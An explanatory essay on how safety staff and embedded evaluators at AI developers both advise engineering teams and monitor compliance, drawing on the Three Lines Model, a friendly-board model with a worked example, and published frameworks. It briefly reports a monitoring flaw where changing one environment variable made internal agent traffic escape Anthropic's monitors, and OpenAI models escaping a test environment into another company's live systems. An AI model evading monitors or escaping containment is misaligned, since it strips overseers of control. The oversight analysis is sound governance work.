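# When safety staff inside AI developers both advise and monitor

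## What advising and monitoring mean inside an AI developer

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to work on safety. Much of their work is helping colleagues, for example by suggesting a test, finding a hole in a filter, or telling a product team how somebody might misuse a new feature. Before a release, some of the same people also have to judge whether the model and its safeguards meet the company's published commitments. The staff who know enough to make that judgment have often spent months helping to build what they are judging. Since 2026, a small number of outsiders who work inside these companies have been in a similar position.

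An *advising role* means helping a team work more safely, with the team free to accept or reject the help. A *monitoring role* means judging whether a team or company has met a rule or commitment, and reporting the judgment to someone who can act on it, such as an executive, the board of directors or a regulator. A person or team that holds both roles towards the same people has a *dual role*. An adviser who thinks a safeguard is weak need only tell the team, while a monitor has to report it to someone else.

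### A safeguard in March, a verdict in June

Suppose a company is preparing to release a model with extensive knowledge of biology. In March, a safety researcher meets with the engineers building a filter to block requests for help making a pathogen. The engineers mention that the filter does badly in long conversations and that nobody has had time to test it in languages other than English. The researcher suggests adding a second filter to screen the model's answers, and the engineers build it. In June, two weeks before the launch, the company asks the same researcher to state in writing whether the safeguard meets its frontier safety policy.

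A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published account of the severe risks it will test its models for and what it will do to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has compared these policies, describes them as commitments "to evaluate and mitigate severe risks". Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. All three provide for outsiders to check some of the work, but with qualifiers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Legislators have begun to ask for more. SB 315, an Illinois law, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework of this kind and hire a third party every year to audit their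 compliance. The June statement is therefore a claim about a public promise, and people outside the company may rely on it.

Two groups now need to trust the researcher, in different ways. The engineers have to believe that they can mention the long conversations without regretting it. Otherwise they will show little *candour*, the willingness of staff to tell an adviser or monitor about problems they could have kept quiet, and an adviser can't help with problems that nobody mentions. Boards, governments and the public, who mostly never meet the engineers, have to trust the researcher's verdict, which means believing that the researcher looked hard and would have written "no" if the answer was no.

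A company can protect the engineers' trust in the researcher while damaging the directors' trust, or the reverse. If it promises the engineers that what they tell the researcher will stay confidential, they talk freely and the filter gets better, but a director who reads that the safeguard meets the policy can't tell what the researcher heard and left out. If the researcher must instead pass every known weakness to the board, the report is more useful to the directors, at least until the engineers learn to stop mentioning weaknesses. How much the engineers hold back will depend on what they expect to happen to the information, and a simple model of disclosure can make that relationship exact.

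The March job and the June job can interfere with each other in three ways. Engineers who know in March that the researcher will report on them in June have a reason to say less. The researcher also faces *self-review*, which means judging work that one designed, recommended or helped to carry out. The second filter was the researcher's own idea, so criticising the filter means criticising that idea. Finally, the researcher may depend on the people being judged. If the executive who wants the launch also sets the researcher's pay and can move the researcher to another post, writing "no" could lead to lower pay or a transfer.

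No single remedy solves all of these problems. A new *reporting line* (the person or body someone answers to, who sets their pay and can remove them) might take away most of the dependence, but the researcher would still be evaluating a filter they had proposed. Giving the June verdict to a colleague who wasn't involved in the March work deals with self-review. It probably does less for candour, since the engineers may expect the two colleagues to talk.

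Companies still combine advising and monitoring, and the best reason to do so is that the adviser already knows the work. Someone new to a system may not think to ask about its behavior in long conversations, for example. Charnock and colleagues describe a case from March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One flaw involved a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads from its surroundings. Changing it caused the system to misclassify traffic from internal agents, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The case is good evidence for giving monitors close access to the work, but weaker evidence that they should also be advisers, because the tester came from outside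 and had not built the system.

There are also few organisations qualified to carry out such reviews, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so a developer that wanted two sets of specialists, one to help and one to judge, might struggle to find them.

### The Three Lines Model

Banks and other large companies have long had to decide who helps with risk and who checks, and many use the Three Lines Model to do so. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, published the model in 2013 as the Three Lines of Defense and rewrote it in 2020. A July 2026 update kept the core structure, as Mims explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026).

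The *first line* consists of the people who build the product and own its risks. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, suggests that at an AI company these would be research leads and product managers, who answer to the executive in charge of research or product development. The *second line* consists of specialists who help the first line manage risk and challenge how it does so. Schuett places the risk management team here, along with lawyers and compliance staff who have no decision-making power. The *third line* is *internal audit*, a unit inside the company that reports to the board and not to management. It gives the board *assurance*, a reasoned statement that risk controls work, made by someone who did not build them. The term "internal audit" can mislead because people outside corporate governance use it for any check that a company runs on itself. Schuett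 (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers need the dedicated unit as well as such checks.

The second line is designed to both advise and monitor. The IIA lists its tasks as "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". In Schuett's version for AI companies, the same specialists draft templates, train engineers and advise on how to attack-test a filter, and then count incidents and identified risks to see how well the engineers are doing. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because their support is part of how managers reach decisions.

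The researcher in the example is roughly in the second line, though Schuett thought that AI companies should arguably not put technical safety teams there, and observed that such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Under the model, the June statement is useful to managers and somewhat useful to the board, but the same statement would carry more weight if it came from internal audit.

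Internal auditors work under a stricter rule. They take no management decisions, and they decline to give assurance on any activity for which they are, or recently were, responsible. The board then has to find a qualified third party to provide it. But internal auditors also give advice, and it isn't clear how much advice makes them responsible. An auditor who approved the second filter in March could not give assurance on it in June, but probably could if they had only mentioned that such filters exist. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by the head of risk research at a software vendor, says that even laying out possible designs for a control without telling managers which is best "walks a fine line".

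Some practitioners doubt that a risk team should monitor. The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, argues that such a team exists to help managers make good decisions. In Marks's experience, it cannot give assurance because companies have too few risk specialists for the number of people taking risks. Marks would prefer to reserve the second line for staff who give assurance and report to management. On that view, the June question should not have gone to the March researcher.

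It is unclear how well the model works. In 2022, Schuett could find no good study of whether it reduces risk, although three quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said in a 2015 survey that their organisation followed it. Schuett also collects criticisms of the model from other industries. Second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them. They work close to people who are pursuing profit and can come to share their appetite for risk, which is a form of *capture*, a monitor's gradual adoption of the interests or outlook of those it monitors. They also often lack the skill to challenge the first line in its own area of expertise. If anything, this lack of skill is a reason to keep the dual role, since keeping monitors away from the work is unlikely to make them better at judging it.

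### How outside evaluators came to work inside developers

The Three Lines Model also includes assurance from outside the company. Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested AI models through an interface the developer provided, and saw little of how the developer used and guarded its models internally. Charnock and colleagues describe METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems by an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its staff, systems and documents.

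In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators "employee-like access". A METR team had begun to receive such access by 15 October, when Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

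Amodei's pledge describes a monitoring role, in which evaluators are there "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) quotes the pledge and answers the title's question with a flat no, arguing that METR's staff have social ties to AI companies and that Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes. Some of the roles that followed also involve advising. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent insights "to the company and to the public". Serving both audiences is harder when the public report might embarrass the people who supplied the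 evidence.

The detailed terms of an onsite reviewer's access affect both kinds of trust. Charnock and colleagues, discussing what might worry a developer about onsite evaluators, mention that employees may tell a reviewer in passing about concerns they have not raised with management. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, and has given up any right to block METR's findings. Those terms probably reassure the public more than they reassure nervous engineers.

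Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are tighter. Apollo can't publish information based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so in its report and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule might reassure an engineer that a stray remark won't be published without support, but OpenAI can presumably infer from a request for attestation that somebody has been talking. Apollo must also loop in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected to such lists in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying of employees: "They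 tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list.

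## A model of what teams tell an adviser who can report them

When OpenAI limits which employees an assessor may talk to, or Anthropic encourages its staff to speak freely to METR, the company is guessing what people will tell someone who can report them. Economists have studied much the same question about boards of directors. A board is meant both to advise the chief executive on strategy and to oversee them on the owners' behalf, with the power to dismiss them. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) built a mathematical model of how these two jobs affect what the chief executive tells the board.

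### The friendly board

The chief executive in the model knows things about the company that the directors can't easily find out. The directors have useful experience, but they can advise well only if they know what is going on, so the chief executive gains by telling them. But the directors also use this information to monitor. A board that knows more examines the chief executive's plans more closely and is better able to overrule them, and the chief executive would rather stay in charge. The chief executive therefore keeps quiet if losing some control would outweigh the benefit of better advice.

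Adams and Ferreira also assume that the more independent a board is of management, the harder it monitors. A very independent board would act firmly on bad news, but management might not share it. A "friendly" board, which has closer ties to management, intervenes less but hears more from management. If the company needs advice badly enough, the owners can do better with a friendly board even though it is the weaker monitor.

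The same reasoning supports keeping the two jobs together. Adams (2009) explains in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* that a chief executive in this kind of model has no reason to share private information with a board that only monitors. The chief executive shares information in the hope of getting advice, and the board then monitors better because it knows more. Adams therefore says that a company shouldn't simply hand the advising to management consultants.

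### How well the model fits a safety team

The engineers building the biology filter correspond to the chief executive in the model, and the safety researcher who advises them in March and judges them in June corresponds to the board. The model covers only how candid the engineers are with the researcher. It leaves out the researcher's review of work they helped shape and their dependence on the people they judge.

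Some of the model's assumptions apply easily to AI developers. The engineers know of weaknesses that the researcher may not, and they would welcome help with them. A researcher who hears about a weakness in March will surely ask about it in June, so disclosing one does bring closer scrutiny.

The assumption that a monitor depends on what people volunteer is more doubtful, because a safety researcher can look for flaws directly, as METR's tester did at Anthropic. Independence also may not make a monitor tougher. *Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, an *Academy of Management Journal* study of outside directors, describes the evidence that independence improves board monitoring as mixed.

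The model also has a single chief executive who decides whether to talk, whereas a safety researcher deals with many engineers. Any of them can mention a problem that the others would rather keep quiet, and some may care more about fixing it than about the launch date. The chief executive in the model also has no duty to tell, but a developer can write such a duty into its policies.

The biggest difference is who bears the losses. Adams and Ferreira ask which board is best for the owners, who gain from good advice and suffer if the monitoring is too weak. If a filter against pathogen requests fails, much of the harm falls on people who own no part of the company. An arrangement that suits the developer could therefore easily be too friendly to protect everyone else.

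### Evidence from company boards

In *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) studied what happens when directors spend much of their time on monitoring. They used data from 1998 to 2006 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies of all sizes. Boards do much of their monitoring through three committees, which deal with the accounts, executive pay and the nomination of directors. Faleye and colleagues classed a board as monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three. In an earlier draft, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (2009), which used 10,636 company-years of data, 57% of the boards met this definition.

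These boards monitored better. According to the draft, when a company's share price fell sharply relative to the market (by one standard deviation), the chance that the chief executive would leave rose by 3.3 percentage points under a monitoring-intensive board and by 1.2 points under other boards. Chief executives' excess pay, meaning pay above what the company's size, performance and risk would predict, was 4.6 percentage points lower under these boards. Managers also made less use of accounting estimates to shape reported profits.

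Advice is harder to observe, so Faleye and colleagues studied acquisitions, in which directors often help to choose the target and negotiate the deal. Across 776 acquisitions, the buyer's share return around the announcement was about 1.5 percentage points lower if its board was monitoring-intensive. To measure the overall effect, they used Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets. It averaged 2.10 in the sample and was 0.11, or about 5%, lower at companies with monitoring-intensive boards. The gap was about 0.12 at complex companies, which probably need more advice, and only 0.02 at simpler ones. In a summary of the final paper, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2010) added that companies with monitoring-intensive boards invested less in research and produced lower-quality patents.

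The reason the advice got worse is less clear. The draft's explanation is that directors give a company a roughly fixed amount of time, so more time on committees means less time on strategy. The 2010 summary adds an explanation based on trust, in which a chief executive who doesn't see the board as supportive sticks to safe projects. Neither version measures what chief executives told their boards, so the study is only indirect evidence for Adams and Ferreira's mechanism. The reason matters because a developer can hire more safety staff if they are short of time, but hiring won't help much if engineers are afraid to talk to them.

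One result in the draft fits both explanations. Having at least one independent director who sat on none of the three committees was associated with a Tobin's q about 0.09 higher, nearly enough to offset the loss from a monitoring-intensive board. The gain came from directors who had served for more than a year. They may have had more time to advise, or the chief executive may have found them easier to confide in.

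Struggling companies may also need more monitoring, in which case low value would cause the monitoring rather than the reverse. Faleye and colleagues got similar results when they used boards' early structure to predict later value, but conceded that they couldn't rule out such problems without a controlled experiment.

The improvement in oversight counts against the expectation that tough monitors will learn nothing, but pay, profits and share prices leave records whether or not the chief executive confides in anyone. A safety monitor is in a similar position only if they can run good tests, rather than relying on engineers to point out the weak spots.

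Adams came closer to measuring information itself by surveying all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of Swedish listed companies, of whom 628 replied. Directors whose chief executive often asked them for advice felt better informed about a recent strategic decision. Among directors who worked in the company's own industry, those who mainly monitored felt less well informed. Both results fit the model, though the first may arise because chief executives ask advice of directors they already talk to. Directors gave an average score of 4.8 out of 6 to the statement that they got enough information. This is only mildly reassuring, because directors can't easily tell what a chief executive has left out.

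Later studies of friendly boards mostly support the model, with some complications. Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions*, measured friendliness by social ties between directors and the chief executive. Buyers with such ties had higher returns on takeovers when they stood to gain most from advice, and lower returns when they most needed monitoring. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Friendly Boards and Innovation*, found that companies where the chief executive had social ties to one outside director produced 7.5% more patents than companies with no such ties. They acknowledge that weaker monitoring, which leaves a chief executive freer to take risks, could explain part of this. Ties from a shared education or social activities made a difference, but ties from working together did not. Safety staff and engineers know each other mainly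 through work, so being colleagues may not be enough to make them candid.

Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017) partly disagree in *Independent boards and innovation*. They used regulatory changes that pushed companies towards independent boards, so the companies' own choices are less likely to explain the results. The companies that changed their boards patented more, and other inventors cited their patents more often. However, these companies worked in more familiar areas of technology, and the extra citations went mainly to incremental patents. So independence may not reduce innovation overall, but it seems to make it more cautious, roughly as one would expect if chief executives play safe in front of a tough board.

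### A worked example

None of these studies shows how much less candid people are when they expect an adviser to report them. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice an engineering team faces, and it does not come from Adams and Ferreira.

Suppose a team has found a problem in its safeguard. If it tells the adviser, the advice saves it 4 weeks of work. If the monitor learns of the problem, the team loses *C* weeks to reviews and delays. *C* varies from problem to problem and is spread evenly between 0 and 20. The team knows the probability, *q*, that the adviser will pass a problem on to the monitor. *q* is 1 if the adviser is also the monitor and must act on every problem. If they are separate people who sometimes talk informally, *q* is lower but probably not zero. The team tells the adviser if the time it expects to lose by telling, *qC* weeks, is less than 4 weeks.

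At *q* = 1, teams tell the adviser only if *C* is below 4, which is true of 20% of problems. The monitor learns of all of these, and the team loses 2 weeks on average for each. At *q* = 0.2, the expected loss is only 4 weeks even for the problem with the highest *C*, so all the teams tell. The adviser passes on a fifth of what they hear, so the monitor still learns of 20% of problems. These now include some with the highest *C*, and the team loses 10 weeks on average for each. The adviser can also help with five times as many problems as at *q* = 1.

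Now suppose the monitor finds half of all problems on its own, and the team loses *C* whether the monitor finds the problem or the adviser reports it. A team that stays silent is still caught half the time, so telling the adviser adds only 0.5*qC* to its expected loss, and it tells if that is less than 4. At *q* = 1, 40% of teams tell. The monitor learns of all their problems and finds half of the remaining 60%, which makes 70%. At *q* = 0.2, all teams tell. The monitor finds half of the problems itself and learns of a fifth of the rest from the adviser, which makes 60%.

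| Chance that the adviser passes a problem on (*q*) | Teams that tell, if the monitor finds nothing itself | Problems the monitor learns of | Teams that tell, if the monitor finds half itself | Problems the monitor learns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A monitor with no tests of its own hears of no fewer problems when the adviser becomes more discreet, as long as *q* stays at 0.2 or above. If the monitor can find half the problems itself, cutting *q* from 1 to 0.2 reduces the share it learns of from 70% to 60%. At a *q* of 0.4, however, every team tells the adviser and the monitor still learns of 70%. A more discreet adviser also helps the monitor catch problems that would delay a team by more than 8 weeks. The monitor catches only half of these if the adviser passes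 on everything, compared with 60% at *q* = 0.2 and 70% at *q* = 0.4. A long delay for the team is not quite the same as danger to the public, though a dangerous flaw will usually hold up a launch for longer.

Few advisers would promise to report one problem in five at random. They are more likely to promise to keep problems private unless they are serious. Suppose, in the example, that the monitor finds nothing on its own, and the adviser passes on only the problems that would set the team back more than 10 weeks if reported. Teams then tell the adviser about the half below that threshold and hide the rest, so the monitor learns of nothing. A company might do better to lower *C*, for example by letting the monitor hear of a problem without learning whose it is, as aviation does with confidential incident reports. If every report set a team back less than 4 weeks, all the teams would tell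 the adviser even at *q* = 1.

### Changing the assumptions

The steady 20% in the table depends on an even spread in how many weeks teams would lose if their problems were reported. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of problems that would set a team back less than *x* weeks if reported, then a share *F*(4/*q*) of teams tell the adviser, and a monitor with no tests of its own learns of a share *q* × *F*(4/*q*) of problems. Suppose that 80% of reports would set a team back 2 weeks and the other 20% would set it back 18. At *q* = 1 the monitor learns of 80% of problems, but none of the 18-week ones. At *q* = 0.2 it learns of only 20% of problems, including a fifth of the 18-week ones. Which value of *q* is better depends on whether the monitor is there to track how often small things go wrong or to catch the flaw that should stop a launch. If every report would set a team back between 10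 and 20 weeks, an adviser who reports everything hears nothing, and discretion is clearly better.

A duty to tell changes the result only if someone can catch the teams that break it. If the monitor finds nothing itself, a team that hides a problem is never penalized. If the monitor finds half of all problems, and a team caught hiding one loses a further 12 weeks, hiding a problem adds an average of 6 weeks to the team's loss. That is enough to make every team tell even at *q* = 1, so the monitor learns of every problem. In practice, the company would have to show that the team knew about the problem. Engineers who never test the filter in other languages have nothing to disclose, so a strict duty might discourage testing.

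Engineers may also want somebody to hear about a problem. If seeing it fixed is worth as much to them as 6 weeks of work, half the teams tell the adviser at *q* = 1 even when the monitor finds nothing itself, and the monitor learns of 50% of problems rather than 20%. For an engineer whose manager has dismissed a concern, a report to the monitor may not be a drawback. That engineer is more likely to talk if *q* is high, and a promise of confidentiality could discourage them.

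## Internal safety teams that help build models and judge their release

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published frameworks, findings about a model's risks go to executives who also decide whether to launch it. The frameworks also describe who recommends safeguards, who judges them and who can object. Google DeepMind has published less about its arrangements.

### Who recommends and who decides

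OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns a Safety Advisory Group to oversee the company's safety commitments. Its members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, and they recommend what kind of safeguards a model needs and how strong they should be. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the group also evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies, and The Decoder reports that it assesses whether existing measures are sufficient. Members may therefore judge safeguards that they recommended.

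According to AiNews, the group can recommend a release, ask for stronger protections or call for a delay, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company expects its leaders to act on the group's guidance.

When leaders accept the risk that remains, OpenAI records why. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, says that this justification draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and on outside experts "as available and appropriate". The justification must also cover the conditions under which it might stop holding, which gives a later monitor something specific to check. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, so the Safety Advisory Group is still central.

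The Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership, on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 on terms that let this committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee doesn't help build safeguards, so its members have little of their own work to review. But like the very independent board in Adams and Ferreira's model, they know mostly what managers and staff choose to tell them.

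In April 2025, Google DeepMind said that its Responsibility and Safety Council both evaluates projects against the company's AI principles and advises the research and product teams. The chief operating officer was one of the council's two chairs. The AGI Safety Council, then led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures for more general AI systems. Under the February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google has since revised, councils like these approved the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. Google does not appear to have said how often they have rejected a plan.

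### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives much of this work to one person. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy in unclear cases and proposes changes to it. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a release can go ahead.

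An adviser can say that the engineers were free to ignore the advice, but the officer is responsible for the work itself, so an officer who approves a release is partly approving their own performance. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Someone that senior can probably get a launch delayed when a junior specialist might not, but a chief scientist also has reasons to want the company's models released.

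Another problem arises if the person who finds a breach can also propose changing the rule. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short during the policy's first year, on a page where it still records changes to the policy (Anthropic 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and it argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. That is plausible, and Anthropic published the list voluntarily. But an outsider can't tell whether someone with no part in the testing would have judged the risk minimal or loosened the rule.

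The officer also receives reports from staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy. These reports may well be about the officer's own work, so Anthropic offers other recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. It is less clear what happens when an employee thinks the officer acted honestly but interpreted the policy too leniently, which may be a more common complaint.

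Staff can report anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. In March 2026 it published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This may encourage more candour than the formal channel, since an engineer can raise a doubt without accusing anyone. The board gets a quarterly update on reports, but the public hears of a serious, confirmed breach only if Anthropic chooses to announce it.

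| Body | Advises or judges | Answers to | Who can overrule it | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Both | OpenAI's leadership | Leadership | How often leaders reject its advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Judges | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | Most of its findings on single launches |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Both, and runs the work | Not stated in the policy | The board, at least where its approval is required | Who sets the officer's pay and can remove them |
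| Anthropic's internal reviewers | Both | Not stated in the policy | The chief executive and the officer | Their comments, unless Anthropic publishes them |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Both | Company executives, as far as is known | Not stated | Their verdicts on single projects |

### A release at Anthropic

Suppose the researcher who advised on the biology filter in March works at Anthropic. As before, the engineers design the filter and the researcher suggests the second one. Somebody then has to attack the filters to see whether they work.

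Anthropic does some of this testing itself and also runs *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders who find a way past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all the bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result, but this is a mild case of self-review because it compared the system's findings with those of outsiders.

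Anthropic also has to judge how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Standard tests used to help, but recent models score so well that the tests no longer separate a risky model from a safe one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide how far its models could automate AI research. These staff had used the models closely and were perhaps the best judges available, but they were also being asked whether their employer had reached a threshold that calls for stronger precautions. Anthropic wrote that month that ruling out its threshold for automated research took more subjective judgment than it would like.

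The next step is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and why it considers them acceptable. Under the policy, Anthropic's "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and write the draft. The policy doesn't bar the March researcher from being one of them, so the same person could design part of a safeguard, test it, and then describe to the public how well it works.

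Other employees then comment on the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. In an early trial of this step, Anthropic (2025) asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's own alignment work, to review a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR, an outside organization, also reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for when it would have to rely on such a report.

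The rule for this step has since become looser. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promised comments from "separate internal reviewers". By version 3.4, Anthropic had dropped the word "separate" and promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback, which it said it might use to improve the report. The policy's changelog lists a change to the use of internal feedback under version 3.1, from April, and describes that version's changes as mostly clarifications. Anthropic's website announcement of version 3.1 mentioned two other changes and some smaller edits for style and clarity, but not the change to internal feedback.

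The new wording is sensible in one way, because a reviewer who finds a mistake should be able to get it fixed. But a reviewer who helps rewrite a passage becomes partly its author. Anthropic may still use separate reviewers in practice, though it no longer promises to.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the draft and the comments, then decide. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors. A critical comment should therefore reach the directors even if the chief executive disagrees with it. The board and the trust must approve the report beforehand only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

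Many releases happen before any of this. The officer can approve a model's release between two Risk Reports, based on the company's assessments. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of its risks. The policy doesn't set out an internal review of that analysis, so the researcher's June statement might get less scrutiny from colleagues than a Risk Report would.

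Anthropic is much stricter about outside reviewers. Neither the reviewers nor the managers above them may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Few employees could meet that standard, since they depend on Anthropic for their pay and many own shares in it. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

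Many employees can compare what Anthropic says in public with what it knows. It shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with most of the rest. Until July, its policy committed it to sharing the complete report with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. Any of the people who read the complete report could still notice that the public version of the researcher's statement is too favorable to the filter.

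### Eleven months without a filter

The Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed a serious failure in the kind of safeguard that the imaginary researcher worked on. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors whom Anthropic hires to rate its models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the logging of alerts, so no one was alerted. The gap began in May 2025 and affected about 50,000 contractors. Many of the firms that recruited them screened too poorly to stop even an unsophisticated bad actor.

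Anthropic found the problem only after its February report. It then had one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, review the exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 as having a high biological risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the system. Staff read the 62 and a sample of 30 test conversations. They found no clearly malicious use, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low but not negligible, and warned that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely to exist.

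The evidence doesn't establish that self-review caused the eleven-month gap. Someone who builds a filter will naturally test whether it catches dangerous requests and may not ask whether it is switched on everywhere, but a newcomer might not ask either. METR's tester did find a comparable flaw in Anthropic's monitoring systems, which suggests that someone whose only job is to look for such flaws can find them, whether or not they are an employee. Anthropic's staff found the eleven-month gap themselves, which also counts in their favour. In a separate incident in April 2026, contractors used a security flaw to access an unreleased model, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

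For the same report, according to Clubic, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal Slack channels, confidential documents and source code, and asked it to review the section on misaligned models. The review, which took 24 minutes, found the section honest and broadly accurate. It criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because the text did not make clear that a method for keeping certain research data out of training had failed repeatedly. Unlike human staff, an AI reviewer has no salary or relationships with colleagues to protect. But its approval is weaker evidence than its criticism, because Anthropic trained it and the section was about whether models like it can be trusted.

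### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety reports and later criticised the company in public, resigned in autumn 2026 after about three and a half years there. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports that he had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He had therefore helped to write the company's rules and then led the reporting on models they covered. This differs somewhat from self-review in the researcher's sense, because writing a rule is different from building a safeguard, and the author of a rule may be the person who most wants others to obey it.

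Robinson explained the decision in an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes it at length. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, and blamed a culture that starts from optimism about solving problems as they come up. Robinson also criticized *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as faults appear, arguing that it accepts periodic failures, which will do more damage as models become more capable. Robinson asked AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and called for new science to make sure that models behave well when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones.

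OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". It said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring of models during training.

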